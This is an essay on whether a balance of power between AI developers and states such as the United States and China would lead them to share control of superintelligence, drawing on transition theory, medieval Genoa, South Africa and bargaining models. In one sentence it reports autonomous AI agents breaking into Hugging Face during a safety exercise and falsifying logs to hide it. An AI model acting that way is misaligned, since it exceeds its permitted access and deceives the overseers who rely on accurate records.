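# Would a balance of power among AI developers and states lead them to share control?

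## What the claim says and what would make it true

The United States and China, and a few companies in each, lead in building the most capable AI systems. Suppose that these developers are within a few months of each other. Each can study what the others have released, each is training something better in private, and none can be sure of being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work). They could keep racing, or they could agree in advance that none of them will control superintelligence alone.

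The claim is that rough equality among AI developers would lead them to share control, which means giving one another a real say over how they build and use the most capable AI. Political history gives some reason to expect this. Evenly matched rivals have at times negotiated pacts when none could win outright and continued conflict was ruining them all. In these pacts, they limited their own power in return for guarantees of their vital interests.

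An essay on the forum LessWrong, *towards mutually assured cooperation*, argues that the first state to field an AI able to dominate militarily, economically or in cyberspace would threaten every other state. Because rivals might attack before it got that far, the essay concludes that all states should prefer a shared programme under oversight that each can verify. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a contrary view, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that the contest is zero-sum. On this view, whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks) wins and uses the advantage for strategic gain. If that view is right, being close behind a rival is a reason to speed up.

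### What the contest is about

A frontier model is an AI system at or near the highest capability yet reached, and an AI power is a state or company able to build one. Developers train these models on very large numbers of specialised chips, so computing power ("compute") is a main input. Compute is very unevenly spread. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's capacity in clusters of AI chips and China had 15 percent, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*.

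Who leads in AI depends on algorithms as well as compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the compute used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010, while better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by roughly a factor of three each year. Larger training runs favour whoever can buy the most chips. Better algorithms help followers if they spread, because a follower can then match last year's best performance with about a third of the compute.

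AI developers now use AI in their own research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how much this had sped up research at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in training compute, though human researchers still ran the process. The finding covers one company, and researchers at both organisations were quite unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. The acceleration matters for a balance of power because a developer whose models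 speed up its own research may be able to turn a small lead into a larger one.

### The five premises

To get from rough equality to shared control, the argument needs five things to be true.

1. Stalemate: no party can impose its will on the others.
2. Cost: fighting or racing on is costly for each of them.
3. Bargain: each prefers an agreed share to its prospects in the contest.
4. Enforcement: the parties can check the agreement and make it stick.
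5. Duration: the balance lasts long enough for the agreement to take hold.

Parity means rough equality between rivals in whatever decides the outcome of their contest, and it bears most directly on the stalemate. It is hard to judge here because nobody knows for certain what will decide the contest. Two developers could have equally good models but very different stocks of chips. Segal notes that the United States attracts the most talented AI researchers, while China trains close to half of the top tier. A stalemate would end if one party gained a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals. According to the LessWrong essay, it will probably be clear only in hindsight when AI confers such a lead, so a party might believe the stalemate still holds after it has ended, or panic before it has.

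The cost premise depends partly on the rivals themselves. A race, in the strict sense, is competition in which each side gives up safety or restraint to arrive first, and MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even conscientious developers may lower their standards to keep up with reckless ones. External pressure, meaning a threat or burden from outside the rivalry, can also make continued conflict worse for all the rivals, as a common enemy would. The usual candidate in AI is the danger that the systems escape human control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to conceal it. This is an unusual external threat, though, because the rivals create it themselves. A developer that trusts its own safeguards and distrusts everyone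 else's may conclude that winning the race is the safest course.

The bargain premise can fail if both rivals overestimate their chances of winning. Suppose victory is worth 100 to each of two rivals, defeat is worth nothing, and the contest leaves each 15 worse off whoever wins. The winner's advantage, which is how much better off the first to reach superintelligence is than the runner-up, is then 100. With even chances, each rival expects 50 minus 15, or 35, from fighting, so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 35. Now suppose both believe their own chance is 70 percent. Each expects 55 from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both more than that. Rivals a few months apart, each with secret work under way, could easily make that mistake.

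The calculation also assumes that the rivals can divide the prize and that they value each part of it equally. If only one party can control a superintelligence, a bargain may be impossible. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that states would value a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources more than a 20 percent chance of having everything. They add that safe cooperation could produce so much more wealth that even a smaller fraction of it might be worth more than the expected winnings from a contest. Both points make a deal easier, provided that leaders care more about absolute gains than about staying ahead of each other.

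If they do strike a bargain, enforcing it requires verification, which means each party can check that the others are keeping the agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of biological weapons. All major countries would probably prefer a world in which nobody develops them, but such an agreement is very hard to verify and enforce. Even good inspection would leave a commitment problem, in which a deal both sides want fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. The United States and China might each sincerely promise to share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. But once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer needs the other's promise and has lost its self-interested reason to keep its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI might one day ease this problem by enforcing treaties, but the parties would need that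 technology before the promise had to be kept.

Duration involves both the lag, which is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level, and the time it takes to negotiate an agreement, set up its institutions and make them work. For treaties, the second can take years. A lag of a few months looks like parity to a diplomat, but it may not to a research team whose work has doubled in speed, since the team then makes twice as much progress in those months.

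### Parity as a necessary or a sufficient condition

"A balance of power leads to shared control" can mean that AI powers will share control only if they are roughly equal (parity is necessary) or that they will share control whenever they are roughly equal (parity is sufficient). People who argue about the claim often switch between these two meanings, but quite different evidence would refute each one.

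If a clear leader gave others a real say, that would be evidence that sharing control doesn't require parity. The leader might share on principle, out of fear of the technology, or because it needed the others' chips, money or consent. But it might also share because it expected to lose its lead, and it would then be bargaining over a future balance. Such a case would leave open whether a leader with a secure position would ever share.

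Cases in which rivals were equally powerful, knew it, and still raced or fought are strong evidence against the claim that parity is sufficient. Collecting examples of equals who made pacts would not help, because the collection would leave out the equals who did not. Examples of equals who agreed to talk, or who each gave up one dangerous practice, would not be enough either, because the claim is about sharing control.

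The arithmetic above suggests that the "necessary" reading is too strong as a claim about deals in general. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning, it expects 65 from the contest and the follower expects 5. Any division that leaves the leader between 65 and 95 suits them both. That range is 30 points wide, as it was when the chances were even, but it now favors the leader. A follower that can hope for little more than 5 may get money or access to the models but no share of control, so parity plausibly matters more for whether a deal shares control than for whether there is a deal. At 90 percent, the follower expects to lose more than it gains by competing, so there is no longer a stalemate and the leader can wait for the follower to give up.

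Some expert opinion also counts against the "sufficient" reading. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks on cooperation. This is one person's judgement of one relationship, but it suggests why a balance of power might not be enough, since two nearly equal sides can each still hope to win.

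### Companies and states as parties

Segal calls the present AI world bipolar, with the United States and China dominant and middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union hoping for a multipolar one, in which there are three or more major powers and none can dominate the rest. Several American developers compete at the frontier, so a balance can exist among companies even when there is none among states. An agreement between two Californian companies would not bind the Chinese government.

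States and companies also differ in what they can promise. No court has the power to punish a state that cheats on an agreement with another state. Companies are subject to courts and a government that could enforce an agreement among them, but that government can also overrule them. Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal recounts that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk even as its Claude model was supporting American military operations in Iran. He writes that in China there is little question that the Communist Party is in command.

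States that sign agreements on AI depend on companies to carry them out. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while federal spending on nondefence AI research was roughly $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The leading developers also understand their systems better than regulators do. A state that doesn't know what its own laboratories are doing can tell a foreign inspector little. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even a channel for reporting AI accidents would require both governments first to make their own companies report serious incidents.

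### Four degrees of agreement

Agreements between rivals vary greatly in how much they require, from communication through mutual restraint and mutual inspection to joint control, and a modest agreement is easy to mistake for shared control.

Communication means that rivals exchange information without giving up any freedom of action. The United States and China agreed to this much in September 2026, when they announced what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* also describes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for AI-related incidents. Triolo thought an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a notification.

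Under mutual restraint, each side gives up something it could otherwise do. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. He also said this had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The US had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, observed that disputes over chips and export controls continued despite the leaders' warm words. A promise to keep a human involved is also hard to check from abroad, since an officer who approves whatever the machine proposes would technically satisfy it.

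A mutual pause, in which both sides halt or slow the development of more capable AI, is a more demanding form of restraint. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI among the supporters, and Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the opponents. Even if everyone kept to a pause, each developer would still have sole control of its own systems.

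Under mutual inspection, rivals let each other, or an inspector they all accept, inspect their internal work. The closest example so far is one-sided. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz judges in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these fall short of the employee-level access pledged by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

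METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, which began before that arrangement, shows why inspection between real rivals would be difficult. At least in this case, the facts a rival would most want to verify are the ones that would help it catch up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder for others to check, but said that disclosure risked showing others how to go faster.

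Joint control is the degree at which the parties actually share control. Its fullest form is a joint project, a single AI development programme that several states or companies own and govern. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues for one partly because no single country would then control superintelligence, and because each member, fearing that the others might disempower it, would probably insist on checks and balances. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* predicts that such a project would constrain individual countries more than an American government project would. But it focuses mainly on a coalition of democracies, so the United States could share control with its allies and still compete with China as before.

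No such project between the two leading states is on offer. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation of AI, or anything else that might control or restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

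## Why evenly matched rivals have made political pacts, and when they fought instead

Rivals inside a single country have sometimes gone much further toward sharing control than the United States and China have. People who held power, or could have seized it, accepted rules under which they might lose it. According to a theory from political scientists who study the end of dictatorships, they did so because none of them could win, whether or not they believed in democracy.

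The usual starting point is Dankwart Rustow's article *Transitions to Democracy* (1970). Rustow thought a country needed only broad agreement in advance on who belonged to it. Democracy could then emerge from "a prolonged and inconclusive struggle" (quoted in political scientist Michael McFaul's *The Fourth Wave of Democracy and Dictatorship*, 2002). The rivals also had to represent well-entrenched forces, typically social classes, according to the reading notes in *Transitions to Democracy by Rustow (AKA Hot Family Feud)*. Beating an entrenched rival once settles little, because it will still be there afterwards.

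Sweden was one of Rustow's two main cases. Between 1902 and 1907, Swedish Conservatives realised that they could not prevent an extension of the vote, so they bargained over the voting rules and got proportional representation, which they expected would keep the Liberals and Social Democrats from winning a majority. Bishop Gottfrid Billing said he preferred a wide suffrage with strong guarantees to a narrower one with weak ones. The guarantee was a voting rule because nobody could promise what a future parliament would decide.

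Rustow excluded countries where a major push for change came from abroad, so his theory covers parity between domestic rivals and leaves open how much outside pressure adds.

Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter (1986) based the argument on the end of dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America. They divided the regime into hard-liners and soft-liners and its opponents into moderates and radicals. A pact was a deal in which the soft-liners and the moderates guaranteed each other's vital interests. In the definition that McFaul quotes, the parties limit what can be decided, share the benefits proportionately and exclude outsiders from decisions. The southern European and Latin American pacts usually left private property alone. O'Donnell and Schmitter concluded that democracy came from "stalemate and dissensus" and did not need prior consensus.

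The economist Mancur Olson made a more general version of the argument in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He thought self-interested leaders will share power when each is too weak to subjugate the others and they cannot split the country into several small autocracies. If the rival groups live mixed together, a leader who cannot beat the others also cannot retreat to rule a territory of his own, so he must either keep fighting without gaining anything or agree to a truce.

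Adam Przeworski's *Democracy and the Market* (1991) brought in what the rivals know about their own strength. Wikisum's *Democracy and the market*, a set of anonymous student notes on the book, lists three cases that can follow when a regime falls apart:

- The balance is uneven and everyone knows it. The stronger side gets institutions that favour it.
- The balance is even and everyone knows it. Civil war may follow, so the rivals often adopt democracy as a temporary solution, which may not last.
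- Nobody knows the balance. The rivals choose extensive checks and balances, and this is the most stable outcome.

According to the book, as quoted by McFaul, parties that know little about their future strength choose institutions that make their worst outcome as good as possible, with checks on the winner and influence for minorities.

The other theorists say that equality produces a deal, but Przeworski argues that the best deals come when rivals don't know their relative strength, and that rivals who know they are equal risk civil war. Equality and ignorance often occur together, since a close contest is hard to predict, but they are different reasons to bargain. This complicates the claim about AI, because two developers could know they are evenly matched, or be far apart without knowing it.

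### Genoa's clans and the podestà

The history of medieval Genoa, as told by the economic historian Avner Greif in *Building a State*, helps to separate the effect of parity from that of outside pressure. For most of the twelfth century, two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, were each strong enough to do the other serious harm, and no ruler stood above them. During that time, an external threat arrived, disappeared and came back.

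Shortly after 1096, the Genoese founded a commune, a sworn association under elected consuls. The city could make money from piracy or from privileges, which were trading rights abroad such as lower customs duties or a quarter in a foreign port. Mediterranean rulers gave privileges to cities whose fleets they wanted on their side, or at least not against them. Genoa could win privileges on a large scale only when both clans contributed their forces.

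Greif models the relationship between the clans as mutual deterrence. In each period, they divide the city's income, each spends some of its share on military strength, and either may attack. A clan's chance of winning rises with its relative strength. The winner takes all future income from privileges, but both clans lose what they would have earned from joint piracy. They stay at peace as long as neither expects to gain by attacking.

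Every new privilege weakens that peace, because it makes the city more valuable to seize and leaves fewer places for the clans to raid together. Suppose, for illustration, that the privileges are worth 100 and the clans split them evenly, future joint piracy is worth 10 to each, and an attack costs the attacker 20. A clan with a 70 percent chance of winning expects 50 from attacking and 60 from peace. If the privileges double in value, it expects 120 from attacking and 110 from peace. Its rival then has to hire more soldiers to lower its chance of winning. In the model, the clans anticipate this extra military spending, so they stop acquiring privileges well before they reach the number that would make the city richest.

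The record from 1099 to 1154 fits the model. Genoa was at peace, but its clans stopped serving together as consuls after the first years of the twelfth century, and by 1143 they were spending heavily on fortifications against one another. Pisa had at most 60 percent of Genoa's population, yet by 1154 it had won privileges from Byzantium to Spain, while Genoa had them in only a handful of places. Greif's explanation is that a single clan, the Visconti, dominated Pisa and could enrich the city without worrying about a balance of power at home. If he is right, parity kept the peace in Genoa but made the clans less willing to work together.

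The external threat arrived in 1154, when Emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps with a large army to reimpose his control over the cities of northern Italy. Capturing Genoa was now worth less to either clan, since the emperor might take it from the winner. Members of both clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years. Between 1154 and 1162, Genoa gained privileges in all the main trading centres around the Mediterranean. The clans cooperated on trade as well as on defence, as the model predicts if fear of each other had been holding them back.

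In 1164, Emperor Frederick Barbarossa failed to appear for a joint campaign against Sicily, civil war resumed in Germany, and the threat from him seemed to be over. The clans went to war that year. They fought mainly in 1164–69 and 1189–94, and the Manecianos controlled the consulate for most of the time in between. Dividing the income differently to keep the peace would have been hard, because a clan could have used any extra money to pay for more soldiers. The privileges won under Barbarossa's threat also remained, so the clans had more to fight over than before he came. The war does not show whether the loss of the threat or the larger prize mattered more, because both changes came before it.

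The threat returned in 1194, when Barbarossa's son, Henry VI, demanded Genoese ships for another attack on Sicily. This time the Carmadinos refused to cooperate under the old rules and threatened to set up a rival commune. The emperor's agent proposed that a podestà, an outsider appointed by the emperor, govern the city, and both clans accepted. When the first podestà died during the campaign, the Genoese chose the next one themselves. The emperor threatened to treat them as rebels, but they went on appointing podestàs.

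Each clan had given up the chance to run the city in return for protection from the other. A podestà usually governed for one year as judge, administrator and military leader, and brought his own soldiers. Greif shows that the arrangement worked only if the podestà's strength fell within a certain range. He had to be weaker than either clan, or he could have made himself dictator. His weakness also made him hard to bribe, because a clan that took the city with his help would have had little reason to pay him afterwards. But he had to be strong enough to defeat an attacking clan with the other clan's help. He would fight only if the clan under attack fought too, which gave that clan a reason to resist.

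Genoa reinforced this with strict rules. It paid the podestà generously, but neither he nor his relatives to the third degree could marry, buy property or do business in the city. A council chosen by district selected him, so that no clan could control the appointment. After his term, he had to stay 15 days while auditors examined his conduct.

The system lasted until 1339. In its first two decades, Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6 percent a year, up from 3 percent in the previous three decades. Greif (1997), in *Self-enforcing Political System and Economic Growth*, distinguishes the earlier cooperation, which an external threat made possible for a time, from the cooperation that the later institution supported with or without a threat.

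Parity alone did not produce the podestà system. The clans adopted it under pressure from the emperor, whose agent suggested it, thirty years after their first civil war. They also kept their own forces, and Greif argues that the system eventually undermined the order it had restored. Genoa is only one city, and its rivals found a lasting arrangement only after several others had failed.

### South Africa, 1990–94

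In South Africa, each side held a kind of power that the other lacked. The National Party government commanded the army and the police, and the African National Congress (ANC) had no prospect of defeating them. But the ANC and its allies could call millions of workers out on strike and make the black townships ungovernable. The government could suppress an uprising but not get the country back to normal. In February 1990, President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and released Nelson Mandela.

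Both sides faced outside pressure. Foreign banks had refused to renew South Africa's loans in 1985, and the United States had imposed sanctions in 1986. The ANC was losing Soviet support as the Soviet Union pulled back from conflicts in southern Africa. The Soviet retreat also made white South Africans less afraid of an ANC government, because many of them had seen the movement as a tool of the Soviet Union.

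South Africa's formal talks opened in December 1991 and broke down in mid-1992. The government and the ANC kept testing their strength against each other, and thousands of people died in political violence during the transition. The two sides returned to negotiation in September 1992, after mass protests had shown that the ANC could disrupt the country but not bring the government down.

The National Party gave up its demand for a lasting minority veto, and the ANC, which expected to win any free election, agreed to limits on the winner's power. Under the interim constitution of 1993, any party with at least 80 of the 400 seats in the National Assembly could name a deputy president, and any party with at least 20 could claim seats in the cabinet. The constitution also protected property and the jobs of serving officials, and it promised amnesty for politically motivated crimes. The ANC won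 about 63 percent of the vote in April 1994. The National Party won 82 seats, two more than it needed to name de Klerk a deputy president.

The parties had also agreed on 34 principles that the final constitution had to satisfy, and a new Constitutional Court would decide whether it did. The court rejected the first version in 1996. It had no army, so its authority depended on what each side could still do to the other. The new government needed officials, soldiers and investors who could have obstructed it, while the National Party could not reverse the election without bringing back the unrest that had forced it to negotiate. The National Party left the government that same year, and the constitutional order survived.

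Parity is harder to separate from outside pressure in South Africa than in Genoa. Both were present throughout, and they affected each other, since the township uprisings of the 1980s helped bring on the sanctions. The case does count against the pact theory's claim that mass movements spoil negotiations, because the ANC would not have been the government's equal without its mass following. McFaul lists Elisabeth Wood's book on South Africa and El Salvador, *Forging Democracy from Below* (2000), among the important challenges to that claim.

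South Africa also shows that rivals can make a deal even when both know that one of them is about to become much stronger and could then break its word, a risk known as the commitment problem. The National Party could accept this risk partly because its own power would fade over years, so it would still have had some means of resistance if the ANC had broken the deal early on.

### A test on 28 post-communist states

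Rivals in both Genoa and South Africa eventually made a pact. McFaul criticises the earlier research for concentrating on successful democracies and leaving out places such as Angola, where decades of stalemate had produced no pact. The collapse of communism allowed a better test because 28 states abandoned it at roughly the same time, and he could include all of them.

He measured the balance of power by the legislative elections held around 1989–92. He counted the old regime as stronger where the Communist Party or its direct successor won more than 60 percent of the vote, the challengers as stronger where non-communist forces did, and the remaining countries as balanced. For the outcomes, he used the ratings for 2000 from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties.

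| Stronger side at the transition | Democracies in 2000 | Partial democracies | Dictatorships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers (12) | Croatia, Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia | Armenia, Bosnia-Herzegovina, Georgia | none |
| Neither (9) | Bulgaria, Mongolia | Albania, Azerbaijan, Macedonia, Moldova, Russia, Ukraine | Tajikistan |
| Old regime (7) | Romania | Yugoslavia (Serbia) | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan |

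The quickest and most stable transitions happened where one side was clearly stronger, and that side set up a democracy or a new dictatorship depending on its beliefs. Nine of the twelve countries with strong challengers were democracies by 2000, compared with two of the nine where power was balanced.

Few of the balanced countries made anything like a pact. Moldova came closest, because moderates on both sides cooperated, but they never wrote a formal agreement. In Russia, the Soviet government and its challengers nearly settled their differences in the summer of 1991, but hard-liners attempted a coup before the agreement took effect. The coup failed, and Boris Yeltsin, now much stronger, ignored the deal. Two years later, he faced another stalemate, broke it by force and dictated a new constitution. In Tajikistan, the ruling clan tried to restore its dominance, and the civil war that followed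 killed 50,000 people by the end of the first year of independence.

McFaul explains this with the historian Geoffrey Blainey's point that wars between states usually begin when the two sides disagree about their relative strength. Near-equality can lead rivals to negotiate, but it can also lead both to believe they would win, as with the two rivals who each put their chances at 70 percent.

Poland's experience is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that equality leads to lasting shared control. At the round-table talks of 1989, neither the communists nor the opposition movement Solidarity knew how strong it was. They agreed to reserve 35 percent of the seats in the main chamber of parliament for the communists and another 30 percent for their allies. Solidarity then swept the seats open to competition, and Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that the Soviet Union would not intervene. The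 pact had depended on neither side knowing the balance of power, and its concessions collapsed soon after the election revealed that balance.

The table also shows a benefit of parity that McFaul emphasizes less. Only one of the nine balanced countries was a dictatorship in 2000, compared with five of the seven in which the old regime was stronger. Parity did badly at producing full democracy, but it made outright domination less likely. Anyone who cannot be sure that the strongest AI power will be benign therefore has a good reason to prefer a balance, even if it never leads to a pact.

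### What the post-communist test leaves out

With only nine balanced cases, a few decisions about how to classify countries can change the result, and the 60 percent rule did not settle all of them. McFaul counted Albania and Azerbaijan as balanced because of what happened soon after their first elections. Tajikistan's election looked like a solid communist victory, but he counted it as balanced because the ruling elite had split along regional lines. These choices may be right, but they risk treating rivals as equal because they went on to fight. Without these three countries, two of the six remaining balanced cases were democracies and none was a dictatorship.

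He was also asking whether countries became stable democracies, not whether rivals shared control. Some of the balanced countries had competitive elections by 2000, with real limits on whoever was in power, and still counted as partial democracies. That is a disappointing result for a country, but a similar arrangement between two AI powers would be a large step beyond anything they have agreed to.

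The post-communist disputes were unusually hard to settle by compromise. An empire either survives or breaks up, and there are few stable halfway points between a planned economy and a market one. In Latin America and southern Europe, rivals had mostly kept property and borders out of the negotiations. Evenly matched post-communist rivals could not, so they may have failed to make pacts more because of what they were fighting over than because they were evenly matched. If only one party can control a superintelligence, the contest over AI is more like the post-communist cases.

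McFaul himself gave another reply in *The Missing Variable* (2010), where he argues that the international system helps explain why pacts were common in the 1970s and 1980s and rare after 1989. During the Cold War, an opposition that threatened to overturn the existing order risked a coup at home or the hostility of a superpower, so its moderates had good reason to reassure the old elite. Once the Soviet Union stopped supporting communist governments, the stronger side in each country could take what it wanted.

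In his 2002 article, McFaul suggests that if Solidarity had made a pact with Poland's rulers in 1981, while Leonid Brezhnev's Soviet Union was still ready to intervene, the outgoing rulers would have kept more guarantees, and those might have lasted a long time. Outside powers could also push countries towards democracy. Bulgaria and Romania began their transitions with powerful figures from the old regime in charge, but both became more democratic over the 1990s as they tried to join the European Union and NATO.

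I would put more weight on this reply than on the quarrel over coding, because it agrees with what happened in Genoa.

 

Barbarossa's army and the Cold War superpowers both made total victory less valuable or harder to win, and rivals compromised while that lasted. The evidence is thin because it comes from one medieval city and a comparison of two periods that differed in many other ways.

### What carries over to AI powers

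The Genoese mechanism applies most directly to AI because a growing prize can upset a balance of power even when neither rival gets stronger relative to the other, and AI developers expect the prize to grow enormously. An outside danger helps preserve the balance if it makes winning worth less, as Barbarossa did by threatening whoever held the city. An AI system that escaped human control would threaten the winner too, but a rival that trusts its own safeguards will discount that danger.

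Geography is less favourable to a pact between the United States and China. Genoa's clans lived in one city, and South Africa's rivals were fighting over one state that neither could leave. Olson thought leaders would share power only if they could not retreat to separate domains, but the United States and China have separate territories and can each build their own AI. They also do not belong to one political community, which was Rustow's condition. American AI companies resemble the clans more closely, because they operate in the same country under the same courts.

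The rivals in these cases also needed each other. Neither Genoese clan could win many privileges without the other's forces, and South Africa's economy could not run without black workers. AI powers depend on one another for chips, materials and markets, but they can try to reduce that dependence. American limits on chip sales to China are partly meant to keep the advantage with the United States.

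Genoa could hire a podestà, an outsider whose few soldiers were enough to tip the balance between two clans. The United States and China also have no obvious equivalent, so agreements between states over dangerous technology are a closer guide to how a deal between the two countries might hold.

The greatest difference may be how quickly power shifts. South Africa's old rulers lost power gradually, so the new institutions had time to become established. Poland's communists lost their power and their guarantees within a few months. An AI developer whose systems speed up its own research could pull ahead just as fast, and with no election to reveal the shift, its rivals might not find out until the developer no longer needed the agreement.

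## Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Equality among AI developers today is different from uncertainty about who will lead later. Two equally capable developers can know which of them will lead next year, perhaps because one has just secured far more chips. Even when one developer is far ahead, it can be unclear who will lead in the end, because a new algorithm might make today's head start worthless. Przeworski thought rivals wrote their fairest rules when they didn't know the balance of power, and the best-known argument for an early deal on AI also depends more on uncertainty than on equality.

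In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that the United States and China could agree now to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence, because each would prefer a sure 20 percent of future power to a 20 percent chance of all of it. Once one side had won, it would have no reason to sign. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this period of uncertainty a "veil of ignorance", after John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. The chance to agree could also be lost within a country. Almost every American might agree now that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but people who find that AI is about to make them powerful will start to resist such limits.

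Before the current race began, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn proposed something like an insurance scheme in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016). It would be an agreement to redistribute some of the gains from superintelligence, made while nobody knew who would build it. They argued that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none.

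### How wide the range of deals is

Suppose that two sides compete for all future power and that each values a share *x* of it at the square root of *x*. A quarter of the total is then worth half as much as the whole. One side wins everything with probability *p*, and otherwise its rival does. The contest is worth *p* to the first side, so it accepts any guaranteed share above *p*². Its rival accepts any guaranteed share above (1−*p*)². Once both have their minimum, the share left to bargain over is 1 − *p*² − (1−*p*)², or 2*p*(1−*p*).

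At even odds, each side will accept any share above 25 percent, so the range of acceptable deals is 50 points wide. At 80 to 20, the leader wants at least 64 percent and the follower will take as little as 4, so the range is 32 points. At 99 to 1, it is about 2 points. Even odds give the widest range, but some deal exists as long as neither side is certain to win. In the first section's example, a deal was possible because the contest damaged both rivals. Here a deal exists even if racing does no damage, because both sides dislike the gamble.

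Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers the same problem with two more cautious rivals, who value every tenfold increase in resources equally. The winner ends up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. The table applies both assumptions to the same odds, with figures given as percentages of the total.

| Leader's chance of winning | Leader's minimum share (square root) | Range of deals (square root) | Leader's minimum share (tenfold steps) | Range of deals (tenfold steps) |
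|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 1 | 98 |
| 80 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 84 |
| 90 | 81 | 18 | 40 | 60 |
| 95 | 90 | 9.5 | 63 | 37 |
| 99 | 98 | 2 | 91 | 9 |

With square-root preferences, a leader accepts an equal split only if its chance of winning is no more than about 71 percent. With Forethought's preferences, the limit is about 92 percent. The answer therefore depends heavily on how much leaders fear losing. Nobody knows which curve is closer to how governments behave, so these figures can't be used to work out how near to parity two AI powers must be.

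The argument also depends on how much each side could lose. Suppose the loser in Forethought's example kept a tenth of the total instead of almost nothing. At even odds, each side would then accept no less than 30 percent, and the range of splits acceptable to both would shrink from 98 percentage points to 40. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also questions the all-or-nothing picture. It argues that no threshold would give the United States supremacy just for crossing it a week before China, and that the gap in capabilities is what counts. The argument is therefore strongest when rivals expect one of them to pull far ahead but can't tell which. It is weaker if they trust the balance of power to last, because they would then have little to insure against.

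*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario that shows what deal a much weaker follower might get. The United States holds about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and has an AI system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war, and the two governments agree to slow American development, with most of the monitoring on the American side. China might also get the previous generation of models or a payment from American growth. Here, China's bargaining power comes from its ability to start a war, and neither side has much doubt about who is ahead.

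### What leaders want from power

The square root represents the assumption that each additional increase in power is worth less than the one before. A leader who values every increase equally gains nothing from a guaranteed share. With an 80 percent chance of winning, that leader would accept no less than 80 percent of the power, and a rival with the same outlook would accept no less than 20 percent, so no deal would make both better off. The same is true of leaders who care only about their margin over the other side, because each point gained widens the margin by the same amount. Both kinds of leader would need some other reason to make a deal, such as the danger of the race itself.

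Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, describes people who would go further and prefer the gamble. If someone values a share at its square, half of everything is worth a quarter as much to them as the whole, while a coin toss for all of it is worth half as much. He thinks such people are rare. That may be true of the general population, which Bostrom and colleagues also had in mind, but it is less reassuring about people who have fought to lead a superpower or an AI company.

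States do want some things that a modest share would satisfy, above all survival and control of their own territory. This is a second justification for the sovereignty clause in MacAskill and Moorhouse's deal, since each country presumably cares more about governing itself than about governing the other. Similarly, in Tomasik's main example, two movements have equal chances of controlling the first highly capable AI. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Each values victory at 100, so an even chance of winning is worth 50. But if they agree to keep the species the first group cares about most and remove much of the suffering elsewhere, the result might be worth 60 to each. Both gain because they want different things, regardless of their attitudes to risk.

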